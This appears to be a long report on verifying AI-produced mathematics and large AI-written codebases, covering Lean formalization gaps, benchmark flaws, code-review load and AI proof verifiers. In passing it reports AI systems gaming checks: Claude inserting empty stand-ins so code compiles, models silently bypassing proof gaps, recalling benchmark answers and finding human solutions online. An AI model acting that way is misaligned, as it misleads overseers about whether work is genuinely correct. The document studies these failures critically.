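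The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, A to D, and a proof of any one counts as a solution. OpenAI proved C and D, in which an outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that most people who talk about the problem mean the versions without a force. So the claim to have solved the official problem can be accurate, even though many readers will take it for a stronger result.

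OpenAI also published a written proof. In October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. One of their examples is a lemma about solving an equation on a torus, a square whose opposite edges are joined. The lemma bounds the solution, $N^{-1}F$, in terms of the input, $F$:

$$\text{written: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}} \qquad\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m} \le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}$$

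Each norm is the largest size of a function and its derivatives up to the order shown. To control $m$ derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses $m+4$ derivatives of the input and the Lean proof uses $m+5$, so the Lean result is weaker. In the other example, a bound on the effect of pressure, the Lean version contains an extra quantity that depends on how sharply the velocity changes. It also uses a different argument, and the written bound doesn't follow from it.

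Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI's answer is that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. That is plausible, but if there are two proofs, the computer has checked only one of them, which is the main point.

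For example, Bastounis and colleagues wrote a bad proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. It factors the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at $x=0$ the polynomial is 1 and this product is −1, and then declares both factors nonnegative. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument in Lean. The model found the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof of the theorem. A user who saw only that the code compiled would have concluded that the bad proof was correct.

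The same thing can happen on a larger scale whenever success means getting Lean to accept the code. The AI uses the written proof as a guide and revises the code until it compiles. If the written proof has a gap, the AI has to find a way around it, and the procedure doesn't require it to report that it did so.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem. But an expert only has to compare one paper with one body of code. Bastounis and colleagues did this for two estimates, using GPT-6 Astra to help spot the discrepancies, and found the manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming".

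The mismatch doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. The extra derivative is probably harmless to the theorem anyway, because the functions in the lemma have infinitely many derivatives. But a mathematician who uses the written lemma in another problem, where only $m+4$ derivatives are available, is relying on something no computer has checked.

Authors can at least tell readers where the written and Lean proofs differ. *Quantitative global regularity for Navier–Stokes equations with odd viscosity* (2026), a paper on a related equation, warns that its Lean proof departs from the written one at some steps. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues go further in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. They report a problem in the published argument for one of the component theorems, and a paper of theirs explains the problem and the route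 they took instead.

### The 722 manuscripts

The papers that OpenAI released on October 6th 2026 posed a different challenge because there were so many. The Indian Express's *'Mathematicians did not ask for this'* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 groups of results. Nearly 400 of the manuscripts came with no Lean code. The code for the others may cover only part of the argument, so the share with complete formal proofs may be below the 45 percent mentioned earlier.

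Even if all the Lean proofs were complete, they would save referees less than half the work. Suppose a statement check takes a quarter of a day (an optimistic guess) and replaces refereeing for 325 of the papers. Those papers would need 81 days and the other 397 would still need 611, for a total of about 690 instead of the 1,100 estimated earlier.

OpenAI put the papers in a public repository with rules for revising them and adding citations. The three retractions over a sign error are less than 1 percent of the papers without Lean code, but that figure includes only mistakes that someone has found. An AI verifier has also found errors in OpenAI preprints.

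Mathematicians complain at least as much about the writing as about mistakes. Hindustan Times describes the many recent papers as "almost impenetrable to human minds". At a Royal Society meeting in London on October 29th, many attendees criticized how laboratories release results. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean expert at Imperial College London, told the meeting that the laboratories are doing only one part of the job.

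The Association for Human Mathematics rejects the release altogether. "Releasing over 700 files at once is not a demonstration of scholarship," AHM (2026) wrote, "but a demonstration of power." Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so its view may not be typical. But its complaint about volume is hard to answer, since producing a paper now takes far less work than reading one.

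Lean can't show whether a result is new, either. In August, OpenAI announced ten results with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician still had to confirm that each formal statement matched the open problem and judge whether the result mattered. Specialists who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. Earlier, in October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list, but the model had found correct solutions that other people had already published.

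### Yang–Mills: five physicists and a million lines

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces. Solving the prize problem requires proving that the theory exists, meaning that it makes sense without approximations, and that it has a *mass gap*, meaning that it predicts no massless particles.

On October 26th, 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics* reports that the company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand its new results. Five physicists under David Gross studied the Yang–Mills result, which had a written proof of 1,147 pages and, according to Mint, about a million lines of Lean.

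The committee, made up of Douglas and colleagues, concentrated on the statement check. In an update on November 3rd, they wrote that they were checking whether the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones, and whether the formal proof agreed with the informal treatment. A week later they said they were satisfied, although they did not claim to fully understand the written proof, which would have taken far longer to read carefully even once.

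The statement check also found a problem. On November 25th, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. The kernel would not have revealed this weakness, because the weaker theorem was presumably also true. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the result is still weaker than the prize requires. His argument is about *compactness*, a standard way of proving that a limit exists. The sequence 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on never converges, but it stays within fixed bounds, and a theorem guarantees that any such sequence contains a part that converges. Here one part converges to 1 and another to −1. The theorem guarantees that a limit exists, but doesn't identify it or rule out others.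 Likewise, a physicist can approximate Yang–Mills theory on ever finer grids and prove by compactness that some of the approximations converge, yet know very little about the theory they converge to.

In their official description of the prize problem, Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten exclude proofs of existence by compactness alone, unless other methods establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory. Woit says OpenAI's proof is of the excluded kind and that the company has established neither the mass gap nor anything comparable. He makes a similar complaint about OpenAI's claim to have found a "unified completion of the Standard Model", the accepted theory of particles, because the claimed completion has no Higgs field.

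Mint reports that the committee reached a different verdict, judging that the proof satisfies the existence part of the problem. Jaffe, who helped write the exclusion, is one of its five members. The committee's statement of November 25th doesn't mention compactness, but the stronger tests are a partial answer because they establish something about the limit, though it is less clear that they establish as much as the description requires. Everyone in this dispute can accept that the Lean proof is valid and still disagree, because the dispute is about how to interpret a paragraph of English.

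Experts in quantum field theory have disagreed about definitions even for the free field, the simplest case, in which particles never interact. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) proves in Lean that the free field satisfies the Glimm–Jaffe axioms, a variant of an older list by Osterwalder and Schrader. The blog post *Formalization of QFT?* replied that the older axioms are different and would have been easier to verify, and that most of the work had gone into fitting the theory to a framework that suits only one kind of field. Similar disagreements are likely over how to define Yang–Mills.

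Even if everyone agreed that the proof is correct, physicists still couldn't explain it. It builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s. To use the proof for the mass gap, somebody would have to know which of its ideas are new and why they work. Witten guesses that the mass gap is "pretty far off", partly because the AI would have no similar earlier work to build on.

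### What mathematicians ask of laboratories

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They formed an independent group, AGMAI, instead. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* lists nine unpaid members, including Witten, Timothy Gowers and Martin Hairer, and states that they have no power over any company's decisions. The group collected more than 600 responses from mathematicians before publishing *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) on September 29th.

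The recommendations begin by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers can't use. For laboratories that do it anyway, the rules depend on whether a human understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual norms apply, and that person should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the laboratory should do the following:

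- Search the literature and cite whoever first introduced each idea, even if the model rediscovered it.
- Have a model rewrite the proof in the style of an ordinary paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements.
- Deposit the result in a repository that no AI laboratory controls and that records every change.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
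- Formalize the proof as far as possible, and state clearly what remains unformalized.
- Explain how it chose the problems, and how many of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve.

Two of AGMAI's proposals on formalization would make an expert's job much easier. AGMAI wants each release to include a "challenge file" containing the bare statement of the theorem, so that a program called comparator can match it against the finished proof. It also suggests machine-readable links between the written proof and the formal one. With these links, Bastounis and colleagues could have gone straight from a numbered estimate to its Lean counterpart, though they would still have had to compare the two.

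The request for failed attempts matters most to anyone who wants to judge the model rather than a particular theorem. A hundred correct proofs could come from 110 attempts or from 10,000, and readers can't tell which from the proofs alone.

AGMAI also calls for laboratories to fund work to understand what they release, with existing nonprofit institutions deciding who gets the money. Many mathematicians would presumably welcome the funding, but it won't quickly produce more people who can read a proof about quantum fields.

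The group and the Yang–Mills committee disagreed about timing. OpenAI had said it was waiting to release the material until the Lean proof was complete. After that, there was "no scientific reason" for further delay, according to the AGMAI statement that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mathstodon. The committee replied in November that its check had shown the value of a short, fixed delay, because it had found the weak theorem and the missing credit before the public saw either. But outsiders might have found them too, and they couldn't test a claim that was already in the news during the delay. The committee conceded that a group shouldn't set the policy it applies. It released everything it still held, marked each item as unassessed, and included the problems it already knew about.

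## Large codebases: tests, samples and human review

A computer can check every step of a Lean proof, but few programs come with a proof that they do what their users want. An organizer judging a program too large to read in full has to combine automatic tests with human reading of selected parts.

### How fast people read code

The 300 lines an hour assumed in the first section is fairly fast for careful reading. Michael Fagan, who introduced formal code inspections at IBM, reported in *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976) that reviewers prepared alone at about 125 lines an hour, then went through the code together at about 150. In one small program for an insurer, inspections of the design and the code found 82 percent of the known errors. Jason Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006) describes some 2,500 reviews at Cisco. People who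 read faster than about 450 lines an hour usually found fewer defects per line than average, though this may be partly because simple code is quicker to read.

In May 2026 a single engineer supervised the rewriting of Bun, a program far too large to read at any of these speeds. Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 rewrote it in 11 days.

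| Code | Lines | Hours at 125 lines an hour | Hours at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original in Zig, without comments | 535,496 | 4,284 | 1,785 |
| Rust version in July | about 780,000 | 6,240 | 2,600 |

A reviewer comparing the two versions side by side would need nearly 4,400 hours to read both, even at the faster speed. That is more than two working years. At its peak the model wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, so a reviewer would need over four hours to read what it wrote in one minute.

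### How Sumner checked the port

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, not Zig, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million separate checks. Sumner made the new code the official version only after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He also confirmed that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any.

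Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. Sumner read a lot of the code alongside the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real discrepancies. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the instructions that had produced it instead of correcting each case by hand.

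The translation took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and most of the remaining time went into making the result compile and pass its tests. After the merge, Sumner's team ran 11 rounds of AI security review. It also began *fuzzing* the parts of Bun that interpret files, feeding them huge numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 fixes.

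By July 8th users and developers had found 19 *regressions*, things that had worked in the old version and failed in the new one. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` check always runs the code inside its parentheses, but Rust's `debug_assert!` is left out of the version that users get, along with any code inside it. One such check contained a step that the program needed, so a feature that updates web pages during development broke for some users but worked in the developers' debug version.

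In another case, the model left a placeholder value of 64 where the original had 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects exceeded the lower limit. The line would have looked harmless to a reader who didn't have the original open.

The 19 regressions are only those that people noticed in the first eight weeks. Sumner also works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and whose model wrote the code. But the port has had a demanding trial, because Anthropic has shipped it in its coding tool, Claude Code, since June 17th. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, confirmed that his copy contained the new version. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the previous release that the new one fixes, so users may well be better off.

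Few projects could copy this method as it stands, because Bun had an older version that showed what the new one should do and a very large set of tests that people had built up over years. A model writing a new program from a one-page description has neither.

### What passing the tests establishes

A passed test shows that the program gave an acceptable result for one input under one set of conditions. Suppose a function averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count. A test with the list 2, 4 runs every line and gets the right answer, 3, but an empty list makes the function divide by zero and crash. *Coverage*, the share of lines that the tests run, would not reveal the problem because it is already 100 percent.

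Tests are even worse at showing that a program is secure. A login page can accept every correct password and reject every wrong one in its tests. It can also write the passwords to a file that any employee can open, and nobody will find this unless they think to look at the file.

The tests can also be wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a problem and the code from before a human programmer fixed it. The benchmark then checks the model's fix with hidden tests taken from the programmer's fix. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem to remove unfair ones.

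The reviewers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many flawed problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team rechecked the flaws they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 problems (59.4 percent). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests covered extra features that the description didn't ask for.

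The 59.4 percent applies only to problems that a strong model often failed, where bad tests are especially likely. The 82 are 16 percent of all 500 problems, though the 362 outside that group may contain more.

These flaws cause tests to reject correct work, but a model can still pass them if it has seen the answer. OpenAI found that every leading model it tried could recall the human fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description left out, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release history.

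OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken, or 27.4 percent of the public tasks. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

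The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little, which let incorrect solutions pass. Engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and agents in 4.1 percent. Such tests are easy to overlook because nothing visibly goes wrong.

By then the best model had passed 80.3 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, or about 587. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, only about 512 are sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Its score is little evidence of whether those solutions were correct.

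### Would the project accept the code?

Even correct tests miss much of what a project needs, such as code that other people can understand and change. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the hidden tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 submissions and concluded that none was ready to use. Four of the 15 had passed the hidden tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation. The staff estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, compared with 1.3 hours for a person to do a task from scratch.

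The sample was small and the judges didn't work on the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both. METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what a project accepts, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, without being told who or what had written each one.

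Maintainers differ in taste, so METR also mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. To allow for this strictness, METR divided the models' approval rates by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent approval would score 50. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points lower than the test scores, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted.

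Many of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or failed to solve the problem, despite passing the tests. METR also expresses the gap as a difference in the length of task a model completes half the time, which makes it look even larger. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this length was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers, though METR warns that such estimates are unstable on this benchmark.

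All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. The models also had only one attempt, while a human contributor can revise a change after the maintainer comments on it. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of acceptable work. An organizer who has only test results should have maintainers review a few dozen passing changes, along with some accepted human ones, to measure the gap for that project.

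### What happens when review can't keep up

Reviewers may also read less as the amount of code grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged *pull requests* per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the main code.

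By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Some human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
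| Approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of changes with no human review rose from 11 to 32 percent while the total number of changes tripled. If both comparisons start from the same months, about nine times as many changes were going through without human review.

Quality did not visibly decline. Developers merged 85 percent of pull requests, down from 91 percent, and the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

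The reversal rate is less reassuring than it seems, because developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem and traces it back to that change. A security hole that no attacker has used yet doesn't affect the rate. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality. The merge rate is even less informative, because software was approving some of the changes by then.

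The study's design is much better suited to measuring output than review. Developers started using AI tools in different months, so He and colleagues could compare how each person's output changed with how output changed for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the usage levels of April 2026, so other changes at the company probably account for some of the doubling. The tools weren't randomly assigned, and alternative methods give smaller effects, some too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The review data have no comparison group and show only one company's trend over time.

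Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from AI developers and found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for the gap.

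### A procedure for a large program

An organizer can decide in advance which code people will review, so that the choice doesn't depend on workload. For example, a team might have 200 expert-hours to review a 300,000-line program that replaces an older one, when reading all of it once would take 1,000.

| Task | Lines read | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rank the modules by the harm a fault could do | | 10 |
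| Read the most dangerous ones in full, at 150 lines an hour | 18,000 | 120 |
| Read 60 random blocks of 150 lines, at 300 an hour | 9,000 | 30 |
| Investigate differences between the old and new programs | | 35 |
| Record who read what | | 5 |

Reviewers should rank code by how much harm a mistake in it could cause. Code that handles passwords, moves money, deletes data or accepts files from strangers belongs at the top, even if it is short and looks simple. Someone who knows the business should help with the ranking, because a programmer may not realize that a routine-looking export is used in the company's tax return.

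The random blocks give an estimate of how common faults are in the rest of the program, with the usual margin of error for a sample of that size. A fault found in the sample can also lead to a complete check for faults of the same kind. In Bun's case, a reader who found the needed step inside `debug_assert!` could have searched the whole program for that command and inspected every use within a day or so.

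The organizer compares behavior by running both programs on the same inputs, taken from real use and from a random generator, and having an expert explain each difference. This could have caught another of Bun's regressions, in which the new version crashed when it read a certain type of text file with an odd number of bytes, while the old one ignored the extra byte. Few people would think to write a test for that, but a generator produces odd-length files half the time. The comparison has to use the version that customers will get, since a debug version can hide faults like the missing step.

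The old program isn't always right, however. The port copied an error from the Zig code that could make Bun write just past the end of a list. Rust stopped the program when this happened, but the old version on Mac and Linux had no such check. Reviewers who treated every difference as a fault in the new program would have wrongly attributed the error to the port.

For a program with no predecessor, the organizer can test general properties instead. For example, compressing any file and then decompressing it should return the original.

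Finally, the organizer should list what nobody has read, in this example 273,000 lines, or 91 percent. The list should give each module's last human reader and the version they read, and note which modules only a machine has checked. An approval shouldn't count as a reading, since about half of the pull requests at He and colleagues' company were approved without comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most open-source changes people made with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them. If a serious fault turns up later, the team can use the list to decide where to look for others.

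### Where the procedure fails

Ranking modules separately works badly for faults that arise between them. One draft of Bun's Rust code passed a communication channel to an outside library to close. The library closes channels after a short delay, but Rust had already freed the channel's memory when that part of the code ended. The library would then have used the freed memory and freed it a second time. To see the problem, a reader would have needed to know both when Rust frees memory and that the library delays closing channels. An AI reviewer caught this fault before the merge, but others of its type appear only when two events happen in a particular order, which may be once in a million runs.

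Organizers can reduce the risk by reading the code on both sides of each important connection together and running the whole program under heavy load. They can also release the program to 1 percent of users first and keep the old version ready. A limited release does not protect against damage that takes months to appear, such as records that the program corrupts without anyone noticing.

The procedure also assumes that the code wasn't written just to pass the checks. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for all the code to compile, and Claude replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He stopped this by telling the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The stand-ins were easy to spot because they did nothing, but it is much harder to recognize a function that handles the tested cases correctly and may be wrong on others.

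Evaluators usually keep some tests hidden from the model. If a program passes all 400 tests that the model could see but only 82 of 100 similar hidden ones, the model has probably fitted the code to the visible tests. Hiding tests may not be enough when the answers are public. METR withheld the tests in its 2025 study, but in several runs the agent found the human solution on the web, and METR had to exclude those runs. Also, once the model has revised its code in response to a failed hidden test, that test no longer shows how the program handles cases the model hasn't seen.

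## Using AI to decide which work experts read

Hidden tests can reject a faulty program before anybody reads it. Nobody can write such tests for a proof written in ordinary prose, so if a model produces 1,000 candidate proofs and the experts have time for 450, somebody has to choose which ones they read. In *screening*, an AI verifier rejects some candidates before an expert sees them. Experts still judge everything that passes, so a flawed proof that gets through only wastes their time. A correct proof that the verifier rejects is probably lost, because nobody will look at it again.

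### How much reading it saves

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 proofs are valid. Without screening, experts read 20 proofs for each valid one they find. A verifier with a detection rate of 58 percent and a false rejection rate of 5 percent would, on average, reject 551 of the 950 invalid proofs and 2.5 of the 50 valid ones. The experts would then read 446.5 proofs to find 47.5 valid ones, or 9.4 per valid proof.

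Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, give the general formula. If $p$ is the share of candidates that are valid, $d$ the verifier's detection rate (they write TNR) and $f$ its false rejection rate (FNR), then

$$\text{readings per valid result kept} = 1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-d)}{p(1-f)}$$

The 1 is the valid result, and the fraction is the number of invalid results that experts read along with it. The table assumes that 5 percent of candidates are valid and that each verifier rejects 5 percent of the valid ones. The detection rates come from a test on research problems from First Proof.

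| Screening method | Detection rate | Readings per valid result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20 |
| One model votes 16 times | 35.9% | 13.8 |
| Method of Nie and colleagues | 58.0% | 9.4 |

Screening reduces expert reading most when valid work is rare. If half the candidates were valid, the better verifier would only reduce the average number of expert readings per valid candidate from 2 to 1.4.

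The formula doesn't count valid results that nobody reads. A verifier that rejected 90 percent of invalid proofs and 20 percent of valid ones would reduce the work to 3.4 readings per valid proof found, but it would also discard 10 of the 50 valid proofs. Nie and colleagues therefore set a limit on false rejections and look for the highest detection rate within it, which they call *one-sided verification*. The right limit depends on what a lost result is worth. A developer collecting training examples may not mind losing a fifth of the good ones, but somebody hoping for a proof of a famous conjecture would.

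### Proposing an error and confirming it

The simplest way to verify a proof is to ask a model several times whether it is right and reject it if enough of the answers are no. Extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model answers no, but they don't make its judgment more accurate. On the First Proof problems, going from 16 votes to 64 left the detection rate at about 36 percent.

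Nie and colleagues built a tool called OSVerify that checks proofs in two steps. First, a *proposer* examines the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text available, and lists anything that might be wrong. A *validator* then takes each suspected error separately and judges 16 times whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. The proof's score is the highest share of "serious" votes that any one error receives, and the tool rejects the proof if the score reaches a set threshold.

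Nie and colleagues separated proposing errors from validating them because a good proposer lists every suspicion, including many that turn out to be wrong, while a good validator rejects false alarms. Confirming a specific error should also be easier than finding one. To test this, they measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen bad item a worse score than a good one. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so 68 percent of the time when it judged whole proofs and 90 percent when it judged single suspected errors. But GPT-6 Astra, not a person, had decided which suspected errors were serious, so the 90 percent figure partly measures agreement between two models.

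The validator has to be strict because one confirmed error is enough to reject a proof. If a valid proof receives ten false error reports and the validator has a 2 percent chance of confirming each one, the tool rejects the proof about 18 percent of the time, assuming the validator's mistakes are independent.

The same problem affects other verifiers that reject on a single objection. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite a proof as self-contained blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion, and check the blocks one by one. They repeat the whole process several times and accept the proof only if every run accepts it. Like requiring a panel to be unanimous, this catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs.

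### How good are the results?

These are the detection rates for gpt-oss-120b when it may reject at most 5 percent of valid solutions. In the last column, the validator had extra training on labeled errors.

| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | Trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam (undergraduate competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition problems) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
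| First Proof (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

Nie and colleagues used weak models to imitate cases where a problem is too hard for the verifier to solve. OSVerify also beat voting on all three sets when they used GPT-5 mini.

The figures are probably somewhat too favorable, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used to report the result. An organizer has to set the threshold beforehand. Nie and colleagues tested this on the Putnam problems by choosing the threshold on 100 other valid solutions. The tool then rejected 45 of 58 invalid solutions and 2 of 50 valid ones, while voting rejected no solutions. They didn't repeat this test on research problems.

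The First Proof set also contains only 35 valid solutions, so a 5 percent limit lets the tool reject one of them. One wrong rejection in 35 is consistent with a true rate of wrong rejections as high as 15 percent. At that rate, the organizer in the example would lose seven or eight of the 50 valid proofs instead of two or three.

The Putnam set may also be flawed, because its valid solutions are the official ones and its invalid solutions all come from AI models. A verifier could score well on it by recognizing polished human writing, and training on similar data could make it rely on this more. In Hard2Verify, where models wrote both the valid and invalid solutions, the trained validator did slightly worse than the untrained one. Nie and colleagues explain this result differently, saying that the validator was already confirming nearly everything the proposer could find.

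### Errors in real papers

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify on 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. It found nontrivial mistakes in every preprint, and OpenAI's own models had overlooked them. Unnamed human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real. The main conclusions of all 11 preprints still held after the mistakes were corrected.

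This makes the tool look more useful for refereeing than for screening. An organizer who discarded every paper with a confirmed mistake would have lost 11 good results. The validator's instructions therefore have to specify how serious a mistake must be to rule out a paper, much as First Proof's editors asked whether a competent mathematician could fix the gap. Nie and colleagues evaluated their own tool on cases they selected and don't report how many of its other objections the experts dismissed.

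Ordinary AI checks had missed errors in other manuscripts too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for more than 50 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude and GPT models found no error. OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the draft, and suggested a fix for each. Liu doesn't explain what the error was, so it is hard to judge how serious it was or why the other checks missed it.

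In that case OSVerify ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model than the GPT-6 Astra used in some of the twelve rounds. Its search method may therefore have mattered more than the model's strength, though nobody tested both methods with the same model. If each of the twelve rounds had an independent 30 percent chance of catching the error, all twelve would miss it only 1.4 percent of the time. Either the chance was much lower than 30 percent, or the rounds tended to miss the same things.

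Liu's second example is an AI-assisted proof of a conjecture about two ways of describing the same algebraic object. OSVerify found a major error in the first version, which another AI reviewer had already checked. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more AI reviews found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the repaired proof.

Liu helped write both the tool and the Manin paper, and people tend to write up striking cases. Neither example shows how often OSVerify itself passes a broken proof. They do show that an organizer shouldn't conclude from a dozen clean AI reviews that a manuscript is correct.

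### What a pass is worth

The best record for an AI verifier's approvals comes from *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The system, which is unrelated to the QEDBench test, writes proofs and checks them with separate copies of a model. Before going through the logic, the verifier compares the statement that the proof establishes with the original problem, word for word, and looks up every cited theorem. The writer has to mark the hardest original steps, and the verifier checks that they are fully worked out.

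In the part of the study that used GPT-5.5 as the verifier, QED produced 214 candidate proofs for 18 research projects. The verifier accepted 17, and experts in the relevant fields agreed with all 17 decisions.

Seventeen proofs is a small sample, however. Even if 16 percent of the verifier's approvals were wrong in the long run, the verifier would have a 5 percent chance of getting 17 right in a row. QED solved only five of the 18 projects, so several of the 17 proofs probably concern the same project and may share their strengths.

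An and colleagues don't report that experts read the 197 rejected candidates, so the false rejection rate is unknown. If only 10 of the 197 were correct, the verifier would have rejected 10 of 27 correct proofs, or 37 percent. False rejections matter less in QED than in ordinary screening, because QED usually makes another attempt after a rejection. The mistake then wastes computing time, but QED may still find the result later.

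Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, had experts read rejected work as well. Their verifier, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each proof eight times and passed it only if no review found a substantive error. The experts then judged 600 proofs without seeing the AI's verdicts. The sample contained equal numbers from four groups:

| AI reviews that found no error | Share of all proofs | Correct | Substantive error |
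|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% | 30.2% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% | 76.4% |
| None | 31.8% | 2.8% | 96.4% |

Among the proofs that passed all eight reviews, 7.5 percent had a substantive error, with a plausible range of 4 to 12 percent. QED's perfect record is consistent with this rate, because a verifier that is wrong in 7.5 percent of its approvals would still get 17 in a row right about 27 percent of the time.

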